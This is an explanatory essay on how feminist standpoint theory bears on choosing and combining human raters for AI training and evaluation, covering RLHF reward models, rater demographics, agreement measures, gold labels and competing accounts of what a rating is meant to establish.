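# Feminist standpoint theory and who labels AI outputs

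## How human ratings become the target for training and testing

Feminist standpoint theory is a family of views about knowledge that feminist philosophers and social scientists have developed since the 1970s. Its defenders argue that a person's place in society shapes what she knows, and that some marginalised positions can give better knowledge of some matters. Critics doubt that members of a social group share a way of knowing, or that disadvantage improves what they know.

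The dispute matters in practice because companies train and test AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems produce. A rater (also called an annotator or labeller) is someone a company pays or invites to judge AI outputs, and a label is the recorded judgement, such as "harmful" or "answer A is better". Developers usually merge the labels of several raters and treat the result as ground truth, the correct answer for training or testing. In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe ground truth as "essentially a construct of human consensus" and add that machine learning assumes a single neutral ground truth for simplicity. If people in different positions notice different things in the same output, the choice of raters affects what a system learns to treat as correct.

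### From one rater's choice to a trained model

After its first training, a language model only continues text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's choices between answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answers people chose. The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, a modified version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method step by step.

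In an invented example, a user asks for a short message to welcome a new colleague who uses a wheelchair, and the model writes two answers. In answer A, she is "an inspiration to us all". Answer B is a plain welcome with the time of the weekly meeting.

A contractor compares the pair of outputs by following the company's instructions. OpenAI asked its raters to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. In the final tests, it told them to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the rater puts herself in the user's place. The harmlessness requirement also covers the colleague, but only for harms the rater notices. Smart et al. stress that such instructions also reflect the values of whoever ordered the labels.

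A rater chooses between two answers, and that choice is the label. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Where several raters judge the same pair, an aggregation rule such as a majority vote combines their labels into one. OpenAI mostly skipped this step because it was cheaper to have one contractor judge each comparison. With only one rater per pair, any disagreement about that pair goes unrecorded, and the reward model combines different raters' judgments later.

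The reward model is a second language model, which developers train on the labels to score any answer. A higher score means that raters would be more likely to choose the answer. OpenAI trained its reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the chatbot answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges the answers at this stage. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, don't use a separate reward model, but Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that they still train on human preferences, so the same questions about raters arise.

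Developers also use human ratings to test models. OpenAI's main measure of success was how often raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs, and they preferred the largest version's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. A blind spot shared by the raters would therefore distort both the training data and the test that might have exposed it.

### What pooling does to a disagreement

Reward models of this sort rest on a formula that ties scores to choices:

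P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Solving for the difference in scores gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two welcome messages and 80 choose A. Training looks for the gap d that makes these choices most likely, which means minimising −0.8 ln σ(d) − 0.2 ln(1 − σ(d)). This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.8, so d = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The gap would be the same whether every rater found the choice close and leaned towards A four times out of five, or the 20 who chose B were the only wheelchair users in the pool, because it depends only on the share of raters who chose each message and not on who they were.

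Taking a majority vote before training loses even more information. A split vote in A's favor becomes a single label for A, just as a unanimous vote would, and the fitted gap grows until something else in the training limits it.

Scores of this kind track raters' choices fairly well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, compared score gaps with raters' choices. The match was very close for a model trained on helpfulness alone and slightly worse for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also wrote that the scores predict other people's preferences only if the raters represent those people well.

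An extreme example shows how much that condition matters. Suppose every rater with a mobility impairment chooses B and everyone else chooses A. If the pool is evenly divided, the gap is zero. If 4 out of 115 raters have such an impairment, the share Anthropic found when it surveyed one group of its raters, the gap is ln(111/4) ≈ 3.32, which strongly favors answer A.

The last stage of training then exaggerates the split. OpenAI's objective was the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by a coefficient β. Leaving aside some extra terms, the best possible chatbot under such an objective multiplies its original odds of writing A over B by e^(d/β), where d is the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 1.39 and OpenAI's β of 0.02, the factor is about e^69. Real training stops far short of that optimum, but it moves toward it, and nothing in the objective rewards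 the chatbot for writing B one time in five.

### Agreement, gold labels and the removal of raters

When raters disagree, a developer wants to know whether someone was careless, the question was hard, or people simply differ. The usual tools for finding out measure how much the raters agree.

The simplest measure of agreement is a percentage. Two people drawn at random from the pool above would agree about the welcome messages with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Ouyang and colleagues report about 73% agreement among the raters who produced their training data. *WebGPT* (2021), on an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, gives the same figure. Agreement would average 73% if every comparison split raters roughly 84 to 16. Since some comparisons are easy, others must split more evenly than that, so an 80 to 20 split is not unusual.

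Percent agreement overstates how well raters agree when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who each mark 90% of outputs "harmless" at random will agree 82% of the time. Coefficients such as Fleiss's kappa correct for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports Fleiss's kappa for red teaming, the practice of trying to make a system produce bad outputs and then judging whether it did. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks and judged how well the attacker had succeeded. Kappa between the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 once the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, which means that people judging the same conversation often disagreed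 about whether the model had said something bad.

Gold labels are an outside standard for checking raters' work. Bai and colleagues describe how researchers carefully label a small sample, send those items to every rater along with the ordinary work, and compare each rater's answers with the gold labels. Raters have an incentive to move towards the gold labels, and newcomers to move towards experienced colleagues. Developers may also reject, or later drop, raters who diverge too much. OpenAI screened candidates before hiring them, using a soft threshold of 75% agreement with the researchers on both flagging sensitive text and ranking answers.

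Such a check helps developers catch people who click at random on pairs, since they will match the researchers only about half the time. But the percentage doesn't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one who sees something the researchers missed. For example, on a 20-item test with six items about disability, a candidate who disagrees with the researchers on those six and agrees on the other 14 would score 70% and fall below the cutoff.

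OpenAI also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about, because it wanted a team that could do this across a broad range. It could not hire by demographic criteria for legal reasons.

Anthropic did not use the filter. Bai and colleagues chose regular raters mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and later found that researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. When raters reviewed one another's conversations in an experiment, those who took up hard topics more often tended to get lower agreement scores. A rater can apparently raise her score by keeping to easy subjects, which developers don't want to encourage.

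### Who the raters were in the early 2020s

InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. About half of the respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian and just under a third as white. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%, but each of these percentages represents only three or four people. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35.

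Anthropic recruited its raters in the United States, and roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. Of the 28 regular raters who later answered a survey, 19 were white and one was Black. Of 115 occasional raters, 94 were white, ten Black, three Asian and one Hispanic, although nearly one in five people in the country is Hispanic. In this second group, 106 people reported no disability. The red-teaming study reports the same figures for 115 of its 324 red teamers, so the two papers evidently draw on one survey. About 50 of the red teamers carried out some 80% of the attacks.

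Other projects were similar. For *WebGPT*, five of 56 contractors supplied about half the data. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes a Google chatbot, lists 116 participants in its safety ratings and reports that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowdworkers.

The best evidence that the small pools did not grossly distort the result comes from Ouyang and colleagues. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had trained on. A fresh set of raters, who had not taken the screening test, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. So the labels reflected more than the quirks of a few individuals. But the fresh raters came from the same vendors, and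 only about 7% of the prompts behind the reward model touched on sensitive content, so a group difference confined to those prompts would hardly change the average. Anthropic's data cannot help because the survey was anonymous, and its researchers say they could not examine how red teamers' demographics affected their attacks.

### Where the judging happens in 2025 and 2026

Those pools belong to an earlier stage of the technology. The online RLHF Book describes training on human preferences as one part of a longer process. Much of the newer work uses tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, so no rater has to compare solutions. Preference training is still used for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, which includes tasks like the welcome message.

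Even for such tasks, a language model may now rank the answers in place of human raters, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Coyne reports that early studies found it did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and was much cheaper. Constitutional AI, a version that Anthropic introduced, adds a list of written principles for the model to apply. An expert can also write a grading rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and leave the marking to a model. For instance, a physician might write a criterion that gives an answer about chest pain points for telling the user to call an ambulance. The model then applies that criterion to thousands of answers that she never sees.

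Human judgement thus shifts towards the people who write the principles and rubrics. Some also enters through the model that does the grading. Coyne observes that when a model decides whether an answer is "harmful", it draws on how that word was used in the vast body of text from its first training. Asking whose usage the model learned is as fair as asking who was in Anthropic's rater pool, but a survey cannot answer the first question.

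People still check the AI models that now do the grading. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), for example, tests whether AI assistants support their users' ability to decide for themselves, with OpenAI's model o3 as the judge. To validate o3's scores, the researchers had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 responses, with about five ratings for each. On a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement, o3 reached 0.583 with the average human score, while individual crowdworkers reached only 0.320 with the average of the others. The researchers take this as support for the AI judge. The result shows that o3 is good at predicting the average, but anyone who consistently holds a minority view will agree poorly with the average, whether or not that view is mistaken. The researchers themselves call crowdworkers "not a source of ground truth", and they made the final judgment by reviewing the disagreements by hand,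 where they tended to side with o3.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a prominent example of published principles, is described by the company as "our public description of how we want our models to behave". According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users give directions within those limits. In March, the company had written in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wanted AI that more people could "access, understand, and help shape".

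The value of care includes attention to the circumstances of people affected by a model's work, including the new colleague, but it does not settle whether "an inspiration to us all" is kind or patronising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so offer little help with difficult cases. OpenAI also acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised document, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Somebody still has to decide what a principle means for a given answer and whether a model has followed it.

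For the welcome message, the judgement that counts as correct could come from the 80 raters who liked A, the 20 who liked B, the researchers with their gold labels, the person who wrote a rubric, or a grader model. Ouyang and colleagues were careful not to claim that their raters, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences. They suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers might want to give more weight to raters from that group, but they did not explain what would justify the extra weight. Those raters might understand something that others miss, or they might be entitled to a say whether or not they understand more. In Coyne's terms, a rating can extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence or exercise authority, and a reason that supports one of these uses may not support another.

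## What feminist standpoint theory claims

Feminist standpoint theory tries to explain when a disadvantaged group understands something that others miss, and where that understanding comes from. Its founders were working on a different problem, which arose in universities in the 1970s when feminist researchers with open political commitments kept finding errors in respected work by scientists who considered themselves neutral.

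In *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Wylie (2012) gives an example from the study of human evolution. Many researchers had assumed that the demands of hunting made us human, and that men did the hunting. When ethnographers began to study what women did in foraging societies, they found that women's foraging supplied as much as 70% of the group's food in some regions. They also noticed that reports described small game as "gathered" when a woman had caught it and "hunted" when a man had.

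Standpoint theorists wanted to know why political commitment had sometimes improved this research, when the usual view of science implies that it should have made it worse. Wylie selected these successes as her examples, and they include an overcorrection, the rival "woman the gatherer" model, which feminist critics judged within a decade to be as flawed as the old one. Her examples show that a political outlook can help researchers find an error, but not how often it does.

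### From Hegel's slave to the household

Histories of the theory, such as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, usually begin with the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. He described a struggle between a master and a slave in which the slave, who shapes the world through physical work, eventually reaches freedom of consciousness. Later readers concluded that we understand the relationship better by starting from the slave's side.

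Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and later the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács turned this into a claim about social class. An employer can regard a wage as a fair price, freely agreed. A worker also knows what happens afterwards, when she has to work at a pace someone else sets. She may still believe the wage is fair, because most people around her do. In the Marxist version, workers therefore reach "the standpoint of the proletariat" only by organising and working out how the system operates.

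In the 1970s several feminists independently asked whether a similar argument would hold for women. One was the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who described her search for "a base in Marxism" for herself and other feminists (Smith, 1977). In a 1974 essay she had urged sociologists to start from the everyday experience of people who work out of sight. The philosopher Harding (1993) explains the reasoning in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*. Women did most of the work of looking after bodies and the places where bodies live, which left men in the ruling groups free to spend their days working with abstract concepts. The better the women did this work, the less it looked like work to the men, who could think of it as something women did by nature. Men who relied on it were then unlikely to ask why it fell to women, or what the economy would look like without it.

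Smith and her colleague Alison Griffith applied the method by studying the school day from mothers' point of view. Much of a school's routine depended on mothers' unpaid labour in making lunches, tutoring their children and volunteering. A researcher who began with the timetable and the teachers could easily have missed this labour.

In *The Feminist Standpoint*, the political theorist Hartsock (1983) developed the Marxist argument in full. Marx held that people's understanding grows out of their practical daily activity. On that view, a distinct feminist standpoint needs some systematic difference between what women and men do, so Hartsock began from the division of labour. As Wylie reconstructs the argument, Hartsock found that difference in women's double contribution. Women worked for wages, as men did, but also had the main responsibility for the household, where they raised and looked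 after other people and made things mostly for use rather than sale. Marx's analysis of the factory left most of this out. Hartsock quoted a passage from Marilyn French's novel *The Women's Room* in which a woman washing a toilet used by three males thinks of the job as "coming face to face with necessity".

Because Hartsock started from labour, she also did not have to rely on a claim about female nature. A division of labour belongs to a particular society at a particular time, and people can change it. But she added a second, much weaker explanation from psychoanalysis, according to which boys form their identity by separating from a female caregiver while girls identify with her, so men and women grow up relating to the world differently.

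In 1986 Harding pointed out a problem with such explanations. Writers on African thought had described Africans of both sexes as having nearly the same traits that feminists attributed to women, such as a sense of being continuous with the world they knew. Men did no more of the child care in Africa than in Europe, so how infants were cared for could not explain the contrast between Africans and Europeans. Harding thought it more likely that both descriptions came from defining a subordinate group as the opposite of European men. Her objection does not undermine the argument from labour.

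The sociologist Collins (1986), in *Learning from the Outsider Within*, wrote about a more specific kind of work, domestic service. In 1940 almost 60% of employed African-American women were domestic workers. They cooked, cleaned and raised children in white households, which they knew intimately but could never belong to. Collins calls this position the "outsider within". One of her examples comes from Judith Rollins, who worked as a domestic for six months as part of her research. Rollins was eating lunch in the kitchen when her employers started a conversation as if she were not there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they did not seem to notice.

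Collins thought that Black women in sociology were in a similar position. Only 21 of the 145 Black sociologists who received doctorates between 1945 and 1972 were women. They had learned the discipline's theories and could compare them with their own lives. Collins reports that they typically noticed sociologists leaving Black women out of their observations, or describing them in ways the women did not recognise, as in the thesis that domineering mothers ran Black families. A white man with the same training had less reason to notice these faults because the theories fitted his experience better.

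### Social location

These writers never agreed on a single theory. A common way of organising their ideas goes back to Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, and the philosopher Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, describes the result as a bundle of three theses, about situated knowledge, achievement and epistemic privilege. (Wylie's own list of 2012 is a little different. It divides situated knowledge into a general and a structural claim, and adds achievement as a further feature.)

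The situated knowledge thesis is, in Wylie's words, that "social location systematically shapes and limits what we know". A person's social location is her place in structures such as class, gender or occupation. It affects what she encounters, what she learns to look out for and which concepts she has for describing her experience. The philosopher Terri Elliott imagined two people approaching the same building, one of whom sees an entrance while the other, who uses a wheelchair, sees a flight of stairs and no ramp.

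A location need not match any category on a census form. Milanovich's examples are people who work overnight and people who regularly ride public transport. Night workers in Seattle and Kansas City learn much the same things about living on an inverted sleep schedule, in part because neither city has many coffee shops open at midnight. Someone who waits for a bus every morning learns things about a city that a driver never needs to know. A developer who asked raters only about their race, gender and age would record neither location.

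The thesis does not imply that a location determines anyone's beliefs. Milanovich treats a shared location as a simplified model of a group, which no member fits exactly. The thesis also leaves open whether one location is better than another for answering a given question, since a comfortable position shapes what people know just as a difficult one does.

### Why a standpoint has to be achieved

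Everyone has a social location, but according to the achievement thesis, nobody has a standpoint automatically. As Harding puts it, "Female feminists are made, not born." A standpoint is a critical understanding of one's social location and how it affects what one knows, and people reach it through political or intellectual struggle, usually with others.

The history of the term "sexual harassment" illustrates the difference. Women had long experienced what the term describes, but many assumed it had happened only to them. Wylie's 2012 address recounts how activists in the 1960s and 1970s compared such experiences and found a pattern. Participants often reported a "shock of recognition". Once the pattern had a name, researchers could study it and employers could forbid it. The women's location had given them the experience, but it took considerable joint effort to understand it as part of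 a pattern.

Milanovich makes the same distinction with a case from the philosopher Briana Toole. Elsabeth, who uses a wheelchair, studies at a college in a tall building, where she has to wait for lifts and for people to open doors that have no automatic button. In an accessibility survey, she lists steps the college could take, while Janie, who can use the stairs, answers that things seem fine to her. Elsabeth's answer is more useful, but Milanovich thinks she does not need a standpoint to give it. Simply moving through the building as she does gives her what Milanovich calls an epistemic advantage, meaning better access to some knowledge. An assistant who went everywhere with her would gradually acquire much of this advantage too.

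If Elsabeth developed a standpoint, she would have an analysis of her situation in addition to knowing which doors are faulty. She might ask how a college came to consider such a building adequate. She might notice that trans students also need safe and accessible bathrooms, and campaign with them. If she had felt ashamed of needing help, she might trace the shame to other people's expectations rather than to her body. Milanovich reserves the term "epistemic privilege" for understanding gained through this sort of reflection. Other authors are less strict. Wylie, for example, uses "advantage" for the benefits of both locations and standpoints.

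The welcome message that calls a new colleague "an inspiration to us all" shows the difference between the two kinds of understanding. A rater who uses a wheelchair may dislike the phrase because strangers have said it to her for doing her shopping. That would be an advantage of her location. If she can also explain that the compliment treats an ordinary job as a feat when a disabled person does it, she can recognise the same assumption in a message that never uses the word "inspiration". She would choose the label "B is better" in either case, so a developer who collected only labels could not tell which kind of understanding led to it.

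Because a standpoint is an achievement, people outside a group can sometimes reach that group's standpoint. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, holds that men can achieve feminist standpoints and that white people can achieve Black feminist ones. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave, and that Marx, Engels and Lukács did not do the kind of labour their theories started from. But she thinks outsiders have to earn a standpoint by listening to marginalised people, studying their history and taking risks for their causes. She also quotes Collins's view that other groups can help to develop Black feminist thought but cannot produce it without Black women.

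The achievement thesis allows that people without a standpoint may still have something to contribute. Wylie surveyed participants in the first major conference on the archaeology of gender, held in Calgary in 1989. Archaeologists had come late to the subject, and she had expected feminism to be what drew them to it. Women made up 36% of the main American professional society at the time but gave 80% of the papers, and more than half of the women who responded to the survey said they were not feminists. Most belonged to the first generation in which women had entered the field in large numbers. Wylie hypothesizes that being a woman in a masculine profession was enough to make them notice assumptions about gender that their colleagues overlooked. Her evidence is one survey of people who had chosen to attend such a conference, so it cannot establish the cause. It does fit the idea that a social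 location can produce insight without a worked-out standpoint. Theorists still dispute how much the achievement thesis adds, and the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright proposes dropping it.

### What epistemic privilege covers

The epistemic privilege thesis, which Wylie calls the inversion thesis, is that people whom a society tends to dismiss as uneducated or unreliable may know some things better than the people who dismiss them. It is the boldest of the three theses and the one critics attack most. Wylie's main example is Blanche, the Black housecleaner in Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam*, who works for a rich white family in North Carolina and solves a murder.

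Blanche has several advantages over the police and the family. People talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she empties their bins, so she has evidence that nobody else has. Her living depends on reading her employers' characters quickly, so she is well practiced at it. She can check her conclusions with other Black domestic workers in the town, who know the family's history. And unlike her employers, she has nothing to gain from believing the official version of events. Blanche is fictional, so she is not evidence that real housecleaners reason this well. The story is useful because it separates the ways a low position could lead to better knowledge, and Rollins's experience in the kitchen suggests that at least the first, access to evidence, is real.

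Another reason to expect an advantage is that marginalized groups depend on dominant groups more than the reverse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of New Zealand, where Māori had to learn English to get by under colonial rule, but colonists did not need to learn Māori. Māori therefore had access to both cultures.

"Better" needs a definition, and the political theorist Susan Hekman complained that standpoint theorists had never given an argument for it. Wylie replies with qualities that philosophers of science already value in a claim, including a close fit with the evidence, internal coherence, consistency with other well-established knowledge and explanatory power. No claim can have all of these to the highest degree, so the weight of each depends on the problem. A group has an epistemic advantage on a question if its members are more likely to arrive at claims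 that are strong in the qualities that matter for that question. Blanche's account of the murder fits a large body of local detail, which is what a detective needs, but it would be of little use to an economist.

On this definition the privilege is, as Wylie says, "neither automatic nor all encompassing". She gives the example of workers in the export factories on Mexico's border with the United States. They know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of a shift, but they may be unable to find out why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia, or whether it will move on to Indonesia. The philosopher Uma Narayan adds that oppression often includes denying people an education, so the same position that gives them one kind of knowledge can deprive them of another. A rater's experience of using a wheelchair may help her judge the welcome message, but it gives her no advantage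 in judging a mathematical proof.

Standpoint theory also allows that members of a group may disagree and may be wrong. Collins argues that Black women share certain experiences but express them differently according to class, region, age and sexual orientation, and she denies that there is a single Black feminist platform for measuring whether a thinker is "correct". She accepts that the outlines of their common standpoint may not be clear to Black women themselves. The thesis is about who is likely to understand something, and understanding its situation very well would not by itself give a group the right to decide for everyone.

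### Strong objectivity

Harding defends calling knowledge from a particular social position objective. She argues that the ordinary idea of objectivity, as freedom from social values, is too weak to keep out bias. Scientists guard against bias by having different people repeat an observation. If one observer's prejudice affected the result, the result should change with a different observer. But if all the observers share the prejudice, every repetition will give the same result, and the prejudice will look like a fact about the world. Anthropologists who all assumed that hunting was men's work could have checked one another's field reports for years without discovering the bias.

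Labels have the same problem. If every rater in a pool thinks that calling a disabled colleague an inspiration is a compliment, they will agree perfectly.

Harding's remedy, which she calls strong objectivity, is to study the inquirers as critically as they study their subject. This means examining how they choose the problem and define the concepts early in the research, as well as how they test hypotheses. For an AI developer, it would include asking who chose the outputs sent to raters and who defined "harmful". Harding thinks that members of a community are badly placed to do this alone, because the assumptions they most need to find are the ones they all take for granted. She therefore recommends starting from the lives of people whom the community has pushed to its margins.

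She claims only that marginal lives supply "the scientific problems and the research agendas", not the solutions, so a researcher who starts from them can still be wrong. The answers may lie elsewhere, for example in the decisions of officials whose policies shape those lives.

Harding's point about repetition seems hard to deny, and it implies that a community needs critics who do not share its assumptions. But a visitor from an equally privileged community elsewhere might notice the same things as a marginalised person. To show that marginalised people are the best critics, Harding needs a further premise, that people who benefit from an arrangement have less reason to question it than people it burdens. This is plausible for housework but much less obvious for the physics of electrons, so it has to be checked subject by subject.

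### Relativism, situated knowledges and feminist empiricism

The central claim of standpoint theory, according to Wylie and Sismondo's *Standpoint Theory*, is that some positions can produce "a privileged perspective, not merely another perspective". Critics often mistake this for relativism, the view that each group's beliefs are valid for that group and nobody can judge between them. Harding rejects this outright. She accepts that different people believe different things, but she thinks that feminist and sexist accounts of the world usually contradict each other, as do the claims that the earth is round and that it is flat. When one rater finds "inspiration" in the welcome message kind and another finds it patronising, a relativist could accept both judgements, while a standpoint theorist would suspect that one rater has overlooked something about how people use the word.

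The theory is also close to the historian of science Donna Haraway's idea of "situated knowledges". Haraway called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god-trick". She held that all knowledge comes from somewhere, but she is not a relativist either, because she combined this with a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts" of a real world. In her sense, a surgeon's knowledge of a hospital is as situated as a cleaner's. Standpoint theory adds that the cleaner's position is the better starting point for some questions about the hospital, and that the cleaner or others would have to work to turn it into a standpoint. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Haraway herself later described standpoints as tools for "more adequate knowledge".

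Feminist empiricists give a different explanation of how science went wrong. In the early version, which Harding named, sexist results were simply bad science, and researchers could get rid of them by following existing methods more carefully. Harding directed her argument about shared assumptions at this view. The philosopher Helen Longino developed a more sophisticated version. Doucet and Mauthner (2005), in *Feminist Methodologies and Epistemologies*, quote her claim that communities, not individuals, acquire and possess knowledge. On such a view, a community becomes more objective when people with different values criticise one another's work, and no group's position ranks above the others in advance.

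A feminist empiricist of this kind would want a varied pool of raters, but she would object to how such pools are usually used, because raters typically work alone and a majority vote counts their labels without giving them a chance to change each other's minds. A standpoint theorist would also ask which kinds of variety bear on the question. In the abstract of her 2012 address, Wylie asks for the "discerning cultivation of relevant social diversity", where others would settle for a balance of partial views. For the welcome message, that means looking for raters with experience of disability rather than adding 50 raters who vary only in age and nationality.

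Wylie nevertheless follows the philosopher Kristen Intemann in considering the two approaches compatible. Researchers can use standpoint theory to identify who might have an advantage, and empiricist standards to test whether they do. She thinks nobody can settle in advance which social differences matter for a particular question. On this view, a developer has a reason to ask whether wheelchair users judge messages about disabled colleagues better than other raters do, but has to investigate their judgements to find out.

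## What a rating is meant to establish

We have to say what a good judgement of the welcome message would get right before we can find out whether wheelchair users judge it better than other raters. A rater might correctly predict what OpenAI's researchers would say without knowing how the new colleague will feel. The philosopher Coyne argues that developers use raters in three different ways and rarely make clear which one they mean.

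### Extension, evidence and authority

On the extension model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every output. A rater should answer as she thinks the designers would. If they disagree with her, they have no reason to keep her answer, because she was only trying to reproduce their view.

On the evidence model, a rater's answer can give the designers a reason to change their minds. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a certain word offensive. Evidence about a fact has to come from someone with relevant knowledge. Designers can learn a community's views from a representative sample of its members, none of whom needs special insight.

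On the authority model, raters decide what the system should do, and their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". He doesn't think a contractor gains this authority just by being hired. A group might have it if its members were a random or representative selection of the population and the company had agreed to be bound by their decisions. One objection is that the company still employs the raters and sets the questions. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies that then act independently of them. This shows that a company could create an independent group, but it hasn't done so if it remains free to ignore the group's decisions.

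Each model leads to different choices about hiring, instructions, checks and aggregation.

| Purpose of the rating | Who should rate | A suitable question | How to check the raters | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold labels from the designers, or agreement between raters | One label is usually enough |
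| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | One label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | A rule that can be defended as fair |

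How to combine raters' answers depends on what their disagreement means. If raters stand in for the designers, a split suggests that some of them misjudged what the designers wanted. If they are surveyed as members of a community, the split is the finding, and a majority vote would hide it. If they have the authority to decide, majority rule is the usual starting point, and it is easier to accept when people who lose one vote can expect to win others.

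For facts, Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each person is right more often than not and makes mistakes independently of the others. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five raters is right about 68% of the time, and among 101 raters about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote among 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Standpoint theorists would expect this wherever most raters share a blind spot, which would also keep their mistakes from being independent. A majority vote is therefore least trustworthy on the questions where standpoint theory predicts that some groups have an advantage. Coyne accepts that the evidence model may require giving some groups' ratings extra weight.

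### The models in practice

Coyne places InstructGPT under extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also screened candidates for agreement with the research team, which fits this reading. But the quoted sentence is one item in a list of influences on the model, which also includes the preferences of the raters and of the customers whose prompts OpenAI used.

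Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant is one of Coyne's examples of the evidence model. The researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and hoped to benefit from "the wisdom of the crowd". It's less clear what the ratings were evidence of, because letting people use their own idea of harm would suit a survey of opinion as well as an attempt to find out what is harmful.

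Coyne's main example of authority is jury learning, a method that lets a developer choose which groups of raters, in what proportions, determine a system's verdict. Its inventors defended it by saying that no classifier can please every user, so "we have to make a choice". But a jury picked by the developer is not the random or representative group that Coyne's account of authority requires.

### How a process can contradict itself

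Mixing the models can lead to what Coyne calls self-defeat, in which parts of a process work against each other. For example, a developer who wants to know what a community thinks, but removes every rater who disagrees with the staff, discards some of the opinions the ratings were meant to measure.

Coyne sees a minor contradiction in how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT. It selected them for agreement with its researchers but also asked them which groups they could recognise sensitive speech about, as if it wanted knowledge that the researchers lacked. This may be less contradictory than he suggests. He allows that designers may aim to track some outside standard, and that they should then choose raters who are good at tracking it. OpenAI may have wanted to catch slurs its own staff would miss, although its agreement test could then screen out the people who recognised them.

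Coyne uses the term "fragmentation" for what happens when vague instructions leave raters to guess their role. If raters are told to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply what she takes to be company policy, another may follow her conscience, and a third may try to predict public opinion. Merging their labels then averages the answers to three different questions. Coyne suggests that fragmentation partly explains why raters so often disagree.

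Misattribution, which he considers particularly serious, occurs when a company publicly misdescribes how it produced its ratings. Suppose a company hires 50 disabled people to judge messages like the welcome to the new colleague. It trains them on gold labels written by its staff, drops the 15 who disagree most often, and announces that disabled people have approved its chatbot's answers. The labels largely repeat the staff's view, but the company credits them to the raters. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering". If a message later hurts someone, the company seems to share the blame with its raters, although it kept most of the control. Other disabled people would also find it harder to object, because the public would believe that the company had already consulted disabled people.

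### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, so the labels work like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one view set out in the developer's guidelines, such as a social media company's content policy. Neither is better for every purpose, but a developer who doesn't choose between them gets labels that neither measure opinion properly nor follow a rule consistently.

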